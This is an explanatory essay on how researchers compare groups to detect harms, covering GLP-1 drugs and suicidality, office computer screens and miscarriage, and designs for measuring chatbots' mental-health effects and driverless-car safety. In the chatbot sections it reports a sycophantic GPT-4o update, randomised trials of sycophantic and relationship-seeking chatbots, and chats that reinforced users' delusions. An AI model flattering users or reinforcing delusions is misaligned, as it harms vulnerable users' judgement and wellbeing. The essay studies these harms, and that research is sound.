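Drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy mimic GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency was reviewing about 150 reports of possible self-injury and suicidal thoughts among people taking these drugs, after Iceland's medicines agency raised concerns. The FDA began its own investigation that month. Saxenda and Wegovy, both sold for weight loss, already carried a warning about suicidal thoughts, based on reports about older weight-loss medicines. The warning gave doctors and patients a reason to notice and report such thoughts.

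The FDA's first look at clinical trials found no link, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency then turned to insurance records in Sentinel, its system for monitoring drugs. *Association of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists with Intentional Self-Harm*, by Kuzucan, Tran and colleagues, compared 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had just started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had just started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes drug. Everyone had at least 183 days of insurance records, which the researchers needed to calculate propensity scores.

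The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 episodes of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors, after weighting. The hazard ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08). When GLP-1 drugs were compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, a third kind of diabetes drug, it was 0.94.

The general population would have been a much worse comparison. It includes many people without diabetes, whose risk of depression and self-harm may be quite different. It also includes people who rarely see a doctor, so their self-harm is less likely to appear in medical records. Everyone in the Sentinel study had diabetes, had insurance and had just received a new prescription for the disease. The two groups also had the same kind of starting date, and a diagnosis code for self-harm meant the same thing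 in both.

Choosing a similar drug for comparison was not enough to match the patients in *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicidality* (2025), a study of British patients with diabetes. People starting GLP-1 drugs had 3.9 cases of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide per 1,000 person-years, compared with 1.8 among people starting DPP-4 inhibitors. The crude hazard ratio was 2.08, but it fell to 1.02 after the researchers weighted the groups by propensity score. In the comparison with SGLT2 inhibitors, weighting lowered the ratio from 1.60 to 0.91. Presumably doctors had preferred GLP-1 drugs for patients whose weight or other problems also put them at higher risk.

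The result can still depend on the comparison group. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts*, a Danish study, gives a hazard ratio of 0.93 against SGLT2 inhibitors but 0.58 against DPP-4 inhibitors. The second result more likely reflects unrecorded differences in the patients on DPP-4 inhibitors than GLP-1 drugs preventing four in ten suicide attempts, since the far larger Sentinel study found almost no difference between GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug researchers, recommends using more than one comparison group for this reason.

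Suicide deaths are harder to study because they are rare. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death* covers nearly 300,000 people in Sweden and Denmark. Of these, 77 died by suicide on GLP-1 drugs and 71 on SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.88, which is compatible with a small reduction in risk or almost a doubling.

The Sentinel comparison covered people with diabetes, but the warning was on drugs sold for weight loss. It also used insurance records, which capture self-harm much better than suicidal thoughts. Other researchers who matched obese patients on GLP-1 drugs with controls had reported about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour in the patients on the drugs. People who seek treatment for their weight may be unhappier than others who weigh the same, and matching on medical records would probably miss that.

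Randomised trials could separate the effects of the drug from the effects of the reasons for taking it. The FDA pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, 60,338 of them on a GLP-1 drug, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression, anxiety or psychosis. Comparing with placebo also ruled out the possibility that GLP-1 drugs and SGLT2 inhibitors looked alike because both raised the risk, as had happened with celecoxib and diclofenac. On 13 January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning from Saxenda, Wegovy and a newer drug, Zepbound. European regulators had concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link (EMA, *GLP-1 receptor agonists*, 2024).

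### Telephone operators and computer screens

Researchers studying a drug can usually compare it with another treatment for the same disease. A new office technology has no obvious comparison, but in the 1980s US government researchers found one for the video display terminal, a computer screen then spreading through workplaces.

In 1980 a cluster of birth defects was reported among the children of women who used terminals at the Toronto Star newspaper. Reports of other clusters followed, mostly of miscarriages. Miscarriage is common enough for clusters to occur by chance. If 1,000 offices each had eight pregnancies and 15% of pregnancies miscarried, about 21 offices would have at least four miscarriages, and people in those offices would reasonably look for a cause.

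Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues (1991), in *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users*, studied two groups of telephone operators in eight southeastern US states. Directory assistance operators looked up numbers on a terminal all day. General operators, who mostly helped with long-distance calls, read numbers from a simpler LED or neon-tube display. The two jobs had the same hours and educational requirements, and similar pay. Supervisors and computers monitored both groups, and the next call usually arrived within a second.

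The researchers interviewed 2,430 women and found 882 eligible pregnancies. The miscarriage rate was 14.8% among women who had used terminals in the first three months and 15.9% among those who had not. After adjustment for earlier miscarriages, smoking, alcohol and thyroid disease, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.38). Women who used terminals for more than 25 hours a week had no higher risk. The study could not rule out an increase of a third, but a doubling was very unlikely.

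Schnorr and colleagues took terminal use from payroll records, which was wise because the women's own answers were inaccurate. About 52% of the general operators who had not used a terminal while pregnant said they had, perhaps because they thought their own display counted as one. Only 4% of the terminal users said they had not. *Video display terminals and adverse pregnancy outcomes* (1993) reports 366 pregnancies among directory assistance operators and 516 among general operators. If terminals had doubled a 15% miscarriage rate, sorting groups of that size by the women's answers would have given a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2.

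The researchers told the interviewers and the women only that this was a study of pregnancy among office workers, so that fear of terminals would not influence anyone's memory. To avoid over-adjustment, they did not adjust for how early a woman first saw a doctor, since the first signs of a miscarriage might have prompted the visit, or for nausea, which can be a sign that a pregnancy is going well.

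Because Schnorr and colleagues compared two very similar jobs, their study could not detect harm from anything the jobs shared. If stressful, closely monitored work causes miscarriages, both groups would have had more of them and the ratio would still have been about 1. The two groups also had similar exposure to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields, so the study mainly tested the higher-frequency fields that only terminals gave off. In another study, researchers measured the low-frequency fields of individual terminals. They found no increase in miscarriages among terminal users overall (odds ratio 1.1), but an odds ratio of 3.4 for women using the terminals with the strongest fields compared with the weakest. That estimate has a wide interval (1.4 to 8.6) and may be due to chance, but the operators study could not have shown whether it was.

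### A cohort for a chatbot

The best comparison group for a chatbot's users depends on why they start using it, since someone who wants help with spreadsheets differs from someone who can't sleep and wants to talk. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, after adjusting for other characteristics. People who had seen a counsellor were also more likely to use it for this. A study therefore needs to record users' symptoms and earlier treatment before their first conversation with the chatbot.

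| People who start | What they are likely to share with chatbot users | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Age, region and medical history, after matching | Many are not looking for help |
| A meditation or sleep app | Stress, poor sleep and a wish for help | The app may itself help or harm |
| A wait for psychotherapy | Distress | Doctors already know about them, so they may diagnose more |
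| A language-learning app | Interest in new software | Distress may be much lower |
| A different chatbot | Most reasons for use | Both chatbots may do the same harm |

For chatbot users seeking emotional support, people who start using a meditation or sleep app seem the best first comparison group. A second comparison with people who start nothing new would help show whether the app was protecting its users and so making the chatbot look worse.

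Researchers would invite people in both groups to join when they sign up, before anyone has come to harm, and ask permission to link their use of the product to their health records. The chatbot company would supply the dates and minutes of use and perhaps a rough category for each conversation, such as work or emotional support. The operators study used payroll records for the same purpose.

Researchers have long linked lists of people to medical registers. *Spontaneous abortion among women using video display terminals* (1990) describes how Danish researchers linked a trade union's membership file to registers of births and hospital patients. Among 214,108 commercial and clerical workers, they identified 24,352 pregnancy outcomes in two years. They had to ask women about terminal use by questionnaire, whereas a chatbot company already has records of its users' chatbot use.

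To protect privacy, an independent organisation could replace names with codes, join the health and chatbot records and delete the key. Analysts would see diagnoses and hours of use, and most of the study would not need transcripts. For an analysis of self-harm among people with obesity, the Sentinel Initiative avoided gathering all the records in one place by sending its request to 14 organisations that hold health data. As a further safeguard, hospitals or insurers could do the same with linked chatbot data and return only totals. They would have to suppress very small counts, because a table showing one suicide in a small town could identify someone.

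The people who decide what counts as a case should not know who used the chatbot. Hospital diagnoses only partly meet that requirement, because a psychiatrist who knows a patient used a chatbot may diagnose psychosis more readily. A review panel could read the notes with every mention of AI or apps blacked out, just as a panel in the rofecoxib trial judged heart attacks without knowing who had taken the drug. Admissions and deaths depend less on judgement than outpatient diagnoses do.

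Such a cohort would have to be large. At the pooled rate for psychosis, each group would need about 90,000 person-years for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 300,000 for the same chance of detecting a 50% increase. A study of people at high risk could be much smaller. If 20% of recently discharged patients would normally return to hospital within a year (an invented figure), about 290 patients in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 30%. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following adolescents with suicidal thoughts, for example from an inpatient unit, and frequently measuring both their chatbot use and their risk. The results of such studies would apply to the patients studied, not to the average user.

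As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cohort study that links chatbot logs to health records and includes a matched comparison group. The closest studies each have only some of these elements. Bergson and colleagues had hospital records but no chat logs and no comparison with non-users. They call for prospective studies that include the logs.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured sleep, relationships and life satisfaction in 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, at the start and after four weeks. The study had a proper starting date and data on use, but no comparison group. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the chatbot, and people who quit because it upset them may not have answered the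 second set of questions. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users of Ash with people who registered but did not become active users. The active users reported better mental and physical health, less use of acute care and better functioning at work. Both groups were interested enough to register, which makes them more alike than users and the general public. But people who are too ill or disorganised to use an app may stay inactive, and the study measured everything at one time. The paper states that its results can't support a causal conclusion and calls for research with insurance claims. If that research also compares the groups' health before registration, it could check whether the active users were already healthier.

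### When almost everyone uses AI

The operators study could not use later pregnancies because, after December 1986, terminals began to arrive in the offices of the general operators, who were its comparison group. The spread of chatbots is likewise shrinking the pool of non-users, and with it the supply of new users to study. Before long, many of the adults who try a chatbot for the first time may do so because something in their lives has changed.

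Researchers can compare people by how much they use AI, but this makes it harder to tell whether AI use leads to harm or the reverse. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, the 2026 survey led by Perlis, found that 10.3% of 20,847 people used generative AI daily and that their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher. Researchers could improve on this with a cohort study that records depression first, sorts people by their AI use over the following month, and counts new cases only after that month ends. This design avoids immortal time bias but not all reverse causation, because early symptoms may have increased someone's use during that month.

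Total use may also be too crude a measure. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for company, or for writing or programming, had slightly more. The association was a little stronger for writing or programming than for company. Academic pressure could explain some of these associations, but the survey still suggests that emotional conversations may not be the only kind worth studying.

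A more promising comparison begins with people who already use a chatbot for work or study. Researchers could match each person who starts using it for emotional support to someone equally distressed who has used it for just as long but still uses it only for work or study. Follow-up for both people would start on the date of the first emotional conversation. The prevalent new-user design, described by Her and colleagues, takes a similar approach to comparing patients who switch from an old drug to a new one with patients who stay on the old one. A rate ratio of 1 would mean that emotional conversations added no risk beyond that of ordinary use, but the comparison would not measure the risk of ordinary use itself.

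## Comparing time periods, model versions and randomised groups

No matter how well researchers match chatbot users with other people, the two groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the same people at different times, comparing a population before and after a change it didn't choose, or randomly choosing who uses the chatbot.

### Each person as their own comparison

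A self-controlled case series includes only people who were harmed, and tests whether the harm tended to happen while they were exposed. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Farrington introduced the method in 1995, and it became widely known through research on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 people each entered hospital once last year with a psychiatric crisis. Each used a chatbot heavily for three months of the year and hardly at all for the other nine. If heavy use made no difference, about a quarter of the admissions, or 30, would fall in the heavy months. If 48 do, the rate ratio is

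(48 ÷ 3) ÷ (72 ÷ 9) = 2.

Someone with a family history of psychosis may have several times the usual risk, but that history is present in all twelve months, so it raises both rates by the same factor and cancels out. Anything else that stays constant over the year also cancels out, even if nobody recorded it, but a change during the year, such as being made redundant in March, does not.

Early illness can produce the same figures. Suppose the chatbot is harmless, and 30 of the 120 people would have entered hospital during a month of heavy use anyway. Another 18 began their three months of heavy use just before they entered hospital because they were already sleeping badly and growing suspicious of their friends. The counts are still 48 and 72, and the ratio is still 2. Comparing people with themselves controls for their stable traits but not for how ill they were at the time. If use and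 illness also each increase the other, as Dohnány and colleagues argue, the ratio will combine a real effect of the chatbot with the bias from early illness.

The method can also fail when the harm changes later use. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* explains that the result is too high if an event makes people avoid the exposure and too low if it leads them to seek it, as when someone takes painkillers after a road accident. A chatbot will therefore look more harmful than it is if parents take away their daughter's phone after she is admitted to hospital, and less harmful than it is if patients start talking to it after coming home from hospital to an empty flat.

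*Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* dealt with a version of this problem. Hospital admissions dipped in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because ill people postponed getting vaccinated, so the researchers analysed those days separately. A similar window would help with patients who take up a chatbot soon after leaving hospital, but not with the 18 people above, because their heavy use began before their admission and counts as exposed time.

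*Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* lists two further requirements, that the exposure should come and go and that the event should start abruptly. Many people now use a chatbot every day, so they have no unexposed time to compare. Psychosis often develops over months, so it doesn't meet the second requirement. Suicide fails another requirement, described in *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, that the event must not cut observation short. Emergency department visits for self-harm fit the method much better than psychosis or suicide.

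It would also suit a case-crossover study, which compares what people did just before the event with what they did at an earlier time. Suppose researchers ask 200 people treated for self-harm whether they had used a chatbot after midnight on the night before they harmed themselves, and on the same weekday four weeks earlier. Of these, 155 give the same answer for both nights, 30 used it only on the night before, and 15 used it only on the earlier night. The 155 provide no information about the effect, so the odds ratio is 30 ÷ 15 = 2.

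Growing chatbot use would inflate that ratio, because people would be more likely to use a chatbot on the later of the two nights. Researchers can measure the growth by asking people who did not harm themselves about the same two nights. If their ratio is 1.2, the corrected figure is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. But a terrible evening can lead someone both to talk to a chatbot late into the night and to harm themselves, and comparing nights won't separate the chatbot's effect from the evening's.

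### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

A simple before-and-after study compares a population's harm rate before and after a product arrives, so its estimate of the product's effect includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in the harm rate of a similar population that the product had not yet reached.

Facebook's early history suited this design unusually well. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public only in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college, so a lonely student couldn't join before Facebook reached their college. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page. They combined those dates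 with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health that ran from 2000 to 2008.

The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the researchers compared colleges that had it with colleges that didn't. This avoids self-selection among students and includes any effect on those without accounts. About 85% of students at participating colleges had a profile by September 2005, so not knowing who had joined made little difference.

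Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate that with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk. It also seemed to grow with time on the platform when the researchers compared students within the same college. They caution that the answers were self-reported and that they couldn't study the effects of features Facebook added later, such as news pages.

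The design assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at every college. In a hypothetical example, depression rises from 30% to 35% at a college with Facebook and from 20% to 23% at one without. Subtracting the second college's 3-point rise from the first's 5-point rise gives an effect of 2 points. But the second college's rate rose by 15% of its starting value. If the first college's rate would have risen by the same proportion without Facebook, it would have reached 34.5%, and Facebook added only half a point.

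Dean Eckles raised this objection in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook started with elite universities and reached community colleges much later, and students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Eckles also noted that dropping either the first or the last group of colleges makes the result statistically insignificant. Dropping the first lowers the estimate from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040.

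An estimate of 0.059 with that error is compatible with both 0.085 and zero, so dropping the group does not refute the original finding. The researchers replied that dropping the first group could make the estimate too low, since its students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook longest. Eckles answered that if they were more vulnerable, their mental health was also less likely to have followed the same trend as other students'. He still rates the design above most research on social media, which often relies on a graph of a national trend with a line marking when some technology arrived. The study is reasonable evidence of a small average harm, but weaker evidence than its significance test suggests.

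### Dates that chatbot users did not choose

ChatGPT opened to much of the world at once, so researchers can't compare colleges that got it early with colleges that got it late. People who take up an AI companion choose when to start, perhaps because something has just gone wrong. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares users' Reddit activity before and after they started with that of three control groups. Users' interactivity appeared to fall by 18% relative to one control group and to rise by 9% relative to another, so the choice of control group can change even the direction of the result.

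Companies and governments have since made changes on dates that users did not choose.

| Event | Date | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | Spring 2023 | Italy and other countries | Some users evaded the block |
| OpenAI releases a sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 2025, withdrawn days later | The same users before, during and after | It lasted only days |
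| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default | August 2025 | Users of GPT-4o and users of other chatbots | Losing a favourite model may itself cause distress |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | Ages 16–17 and 18–19 | Teenagers can give a false age |
| A chatbot has an outage | A few hours at a time | The same hours in other weeks | Most illnesses develop more slowly |

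Researchers have used a few such dates, but the studies identified here measured outcomes other than illness. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after Italy's ban. Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, so the true effect on those who lost access was probably larger. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studies whether households searched the web less after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts.

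*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm by tracking negative reviews of a chatbot app across versions. Most complaints were about filters, access, advertising and performance, while fewer mentioned dependency or possible effects on mental health. Like the Human Line Project's accounts, the reviews can help researchers decide what to investigate but can't give a harm rate.

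Researchers could study how the Character.AI restriction affected self-harm by subtracting the change among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept their access, from the change among 16- and 17-year-olds, but the difference would probably be small. Suppose 6% of the younger group used the app, it had doubled their risk, and a third of them kept access by lying about their age. If the risk returned to normal for everyone who stopped, self-harm among all 16- and 17-year-olds would fall by less than 4%. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the app's age checks as weak, so the share who kept access could be larger.

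The April update is even harder to study in national statistics. A country with 5 million people aged 18 to 64 would normally have about 15 new cases of psychosis in any four days. If the update caused some extra cases, those people might not see a doctor until weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn it. An outage lasts only hours, so studying one could at most help with immediate outcomes, such as calls to a crisis line.

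People can grieve for a withdrawn model, so withdrawing one is not simply the reverse of introducing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, a backlash led OpenAI to restore the older model temporarily for paying users. OpenAI ended software developers' access to it in February 2026. If distress rose after GPT-4o was withdrawn, the model might have been helping people, or it might have made them dependent. Researchers would need to follow users for months to tell a brief reaction from a lasting change in their health.

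### Did harm cluster around GPT-4o?

People who blame GPT-4o may mean its release in May 2024, the introduction of memory across chats in April 2025, or the sycophantic update later that month. Each would produce a different pattern. An effect of the original model should begin in 2024, and an effect of memory should begin in April 2025 and persist. If the update alone was responsible, new cases should rise sharply and then fall, though somebody who became deluded that week could remain ill long after OpenAI withdrew the update.

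The Human Line Project's reports fit the memory explanation best, since their onsets are concentrated between April and September 2025. But Morrin and colleagues had a date for only 86 of the 185 accounts. The form closed in early February 2026, so people harmed late in 2025 had less time to recognise what had happened and report it. That alone could make the numbers fall after September. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that included it. If many people started using chatbots in 2024, harm could therefore have risen in 2025 without any change in the product.

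At Vanderbilt, 24 of 28 cases were recorded after GPT-4o's release, but Bergson and colleagues dated cases by when clinicians wrote them down, not by when symptoms began. About 57% of the period they searched came after the release, so if cases had been spread evenly, 16 would have come after it. The monthly number of cases was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before. As an invented example, if three times as many patients were using chatbots and clinicians were one and a half times as likely to mention that use, those changes would explain the whole increase.

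Reddit posts record what people said at the time. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release. The researchers calculate that an automatic monitor could have detected the increase by October 2024, months before the sycophantic update drew public attention. Publicity about that update therefore can't explain why the rise began.

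The posts show that people were talking more about emotional use, which isn't necessarily harmful, and many described ChatGPT as helpful. The figures are shares of posts, so part of the rise could come from the decline in posts about basic use. The statistical model allowed a trend to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it would attribute a change with some other cause to one of those dates. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim and note that OpenAI had also been rolling out memory around that time.

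The denominator needs to be person-time on each model in the same month, from the same population that the cases came from. A count of ChatGPT's users in each month wouldn't be enough to show whether a model raised the rate of harm, because the number of users, the mix of users and the publicity all changed together.

| Invented figures for one month | Person-months of use | Psychiatric admissions | Admissions per 100,000 person-months |
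|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 million | 60 | 3 |
| Another model | 8 million | 160 | 2 |

The rate ratio is 1.5. Growth in use no longer distorts it, and general publicity about chatbots should affect both rows. News about GPT-4o in particular could still make doctors more likely to ask about that model, so the count should include every admission, whatever the notes mention.

Self-selection could also return when users choose their model version. After August 2025, people who paid to go back to GPT-4o were presumably more attached to it than those who accepted GPT-5, so a higher rate among them would be weak evidence about the model's effect. If OpenAI had first given GPT-4o to a random tenth of its accounts, the early weeks would have provided a much better comparison. The company would have needed to record which accounts received which version and link that record to admissions.

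### What a national register could detect

National health registers avoid the problems of volunteer samples and keyword searches, because they record psychosis whether or not anyone mentions AI. But the effect may be too small to isolate in register data. The strict estimate from Scott Alexander's survey is one extra case per 100,000 people a year, which would raise the incidence of psychosis by about 4%.

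| People aged 18–64 | Usual new cases a year | Extra cases | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 931 | 35 | ±31 |
| 35 million | 9,310 | 350 | ±96 |

In the smaller country, a single year's increase would be hard to tell from chance. In the larger country, researchers could detect a 4% change but would struggle to explain it, because changes in drug use, migration, access to clinics or recording practice could each move the rate by that much. The pandemic also makes the years just before ChatGPT an awkward baseline.

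Mental health was changing long before chatbots became popular. Braghieri and colleagues cite a US survey in which the number of people aged 18 to 23 reporting a major depressive episode rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Someone who compared only the start and end of a similar period after 2022 could mistake a continuing trend for an effect of AI. A flat rate of psychosis wouldn't rule out harm from chatbots either, because some other cause might have declined.

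If most of the extra cases were among young adults, studying them separately would make an effect easier to find. For example, if young adults were an eighth of the adult population and had all the extra cases, one extra case per 100,000 adults would mean 8 extra cases per 100,000 young adults, an increase of about 18% on the usual rate for ages 18 to 24. Researchers could compare that change with the change among people in their fifties, though cannabis and other influences may also affect the young more. A better analysis would compare regions where chatbot use grew at different speeds, and check whether their case rates followed similar trends before 2022.

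### Randomised trials of chatbot use

In a randomised trial, early illness can't determine who gets the chatbot. But some trials compare only different kinds of chatbot use, so they can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen conversations. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both changes, because all nine groups used a chatbot and there was no group without AI to compare them with.

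The trial also linked heavier use to loneliness and dependence, but Fang and colleagues did not randomise how long people talked, so heavier use could have caused these problems or resulted from them. The random assignment supports comparisons between the groups. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

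Trials can compare versions of a model in the same way. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths of that behaviour for four weeks. More relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended. They also ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people had only one session, and found that a month of regular use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. Because the second group had also used the AI once, this compared more use with less.

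*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no assigned AI, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with others. The difference in ratings is evidence that sycophancy lowered satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether either chatbot was worse than having no assigned AI.

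A much smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games, a harmless pastime, for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed an average effect as small as the one Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook.

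As non-users become scarce, researchers can also randomly assign users to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Relative to the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. They found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

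The result is notable because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable. Participants also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. Dropout also differed, with 86% of the longer group completing the final survey compared with 74% of the other. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this, but only using characteristics they had measured.

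All of these trials were far too small to measure rare harms. The expected case counts below are based on the pooled incidence of psychosis, 26.6 per 100,000 person-years.

| Trial | People | Weeks | Any group assigned to avoid or go without AI? | Person-years | Expected new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 | No | 75 | 0.02 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | 4 | No | 271 | 0.07 |
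| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 | Yes | 78 | 0.02 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 | Yes, word games | 11 | 0.003 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 | Yes, for 14 days or one day | 24 | 0.006 |

At the usual rate, about an eighth of a case would occur across all the trials combined. Even if no participant became psychotic, the true rate could still be 25 times the usual one. Exposure was also light. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, while people whose chats reinforced their delusions have exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Researchers can't ethically assign someone who is already becoming paranoid to use a chatbot that heavily every night.

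A chatbot company could randomise a protection, such as a limit on very long conversations or a version of the chatbot that challenges odd beliefs sooner. It could introduce the protection for a random half of tens of millions of accounts and give it to everyone else a few months later. The company could use its own logs to check whether conversations changed, but it would need consent and linked health records to find out whether fewer people entered hospital.

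## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Researchers have compared Waymo's driverless taxis with people more thoroughly than any other AI system. The cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in US cities, and a federal order requires the company to report their crashes.

The crudest comparison sets driverless cars' crashes per mile against the national average. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles, according to Waymo's safety page. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). On these figures, the cars appear about four times as dangerous as human drivers.

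Part of the gap comes from mismatched units. When two cars collide, police record one crash, but two vehicles were in it. The 5.9 million crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 vehicles per million miles, which is the rate to compare with a count of Waymo's cars. The rest of the gap comes largely from different definitions of a crash. Until June 2025 the federal order covered almost any physical contact, including incidents that few people would call the police about. In one reported incident, a car scraped its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

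### Tesla's Autopilot figures

A crude comparison can just as easily make a system look safer than it is. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. In early 2021 Tesla reported one crash for every 4.19 million miles with Autopilot engaged, compared with a national average of one for every 484,000 miles, which suggests that Autopilot made driving almost nine times safer.

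Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or another restraint device deployed, while the national figure included every crash in police records. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. They could switch it off in heavy rain or snow, and those miles then counted as manual driving. Teslas were also much newer than the average American car, which is about 12 years old, and fewer of their drivers were young. The national figure counted crashes rather than vehicles, which worked against Tesla, but this error was far too small to offset the others.

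Tesla also reported that its cars driven without Autopilot but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking crashed once every 2.05 million miles. Comparing Teslas with Teslas accounts for the age of the car and the definition of a crash, but not the type of road, and it reduces Autopilot's advantage from a factor of nine to a factor of two. In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall used other studies of where Teslas were driven, and by whom, to estimate the effects of road type and drivers' ages. Adjusting for road type shrank an apparent 43% reduction in crashes to 10%, and adjusting for age as well turned it into an 11% increase.

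Those adjustments are rough because Tesla released only summary rates. The 11% is therefore weak evidence that Autopilot made driving more dangerous, but good evidence that the published figures couldn't show that Autopilot made driving safer. Tesla later revised its past rates and merged the categories of manual driving. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines that change. Outsiders can't check either version without data on the underlying crashes and miles.

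### Building a human benchmark for Waymo

Waymo publishes its miles by location and a list of its crashes, so researchers can match the human data to its driving much more closely. Its benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where its taxis operate. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Using local data also controls for some differences in weather, because neither the taxis nor the human drivers in these places see much snow.

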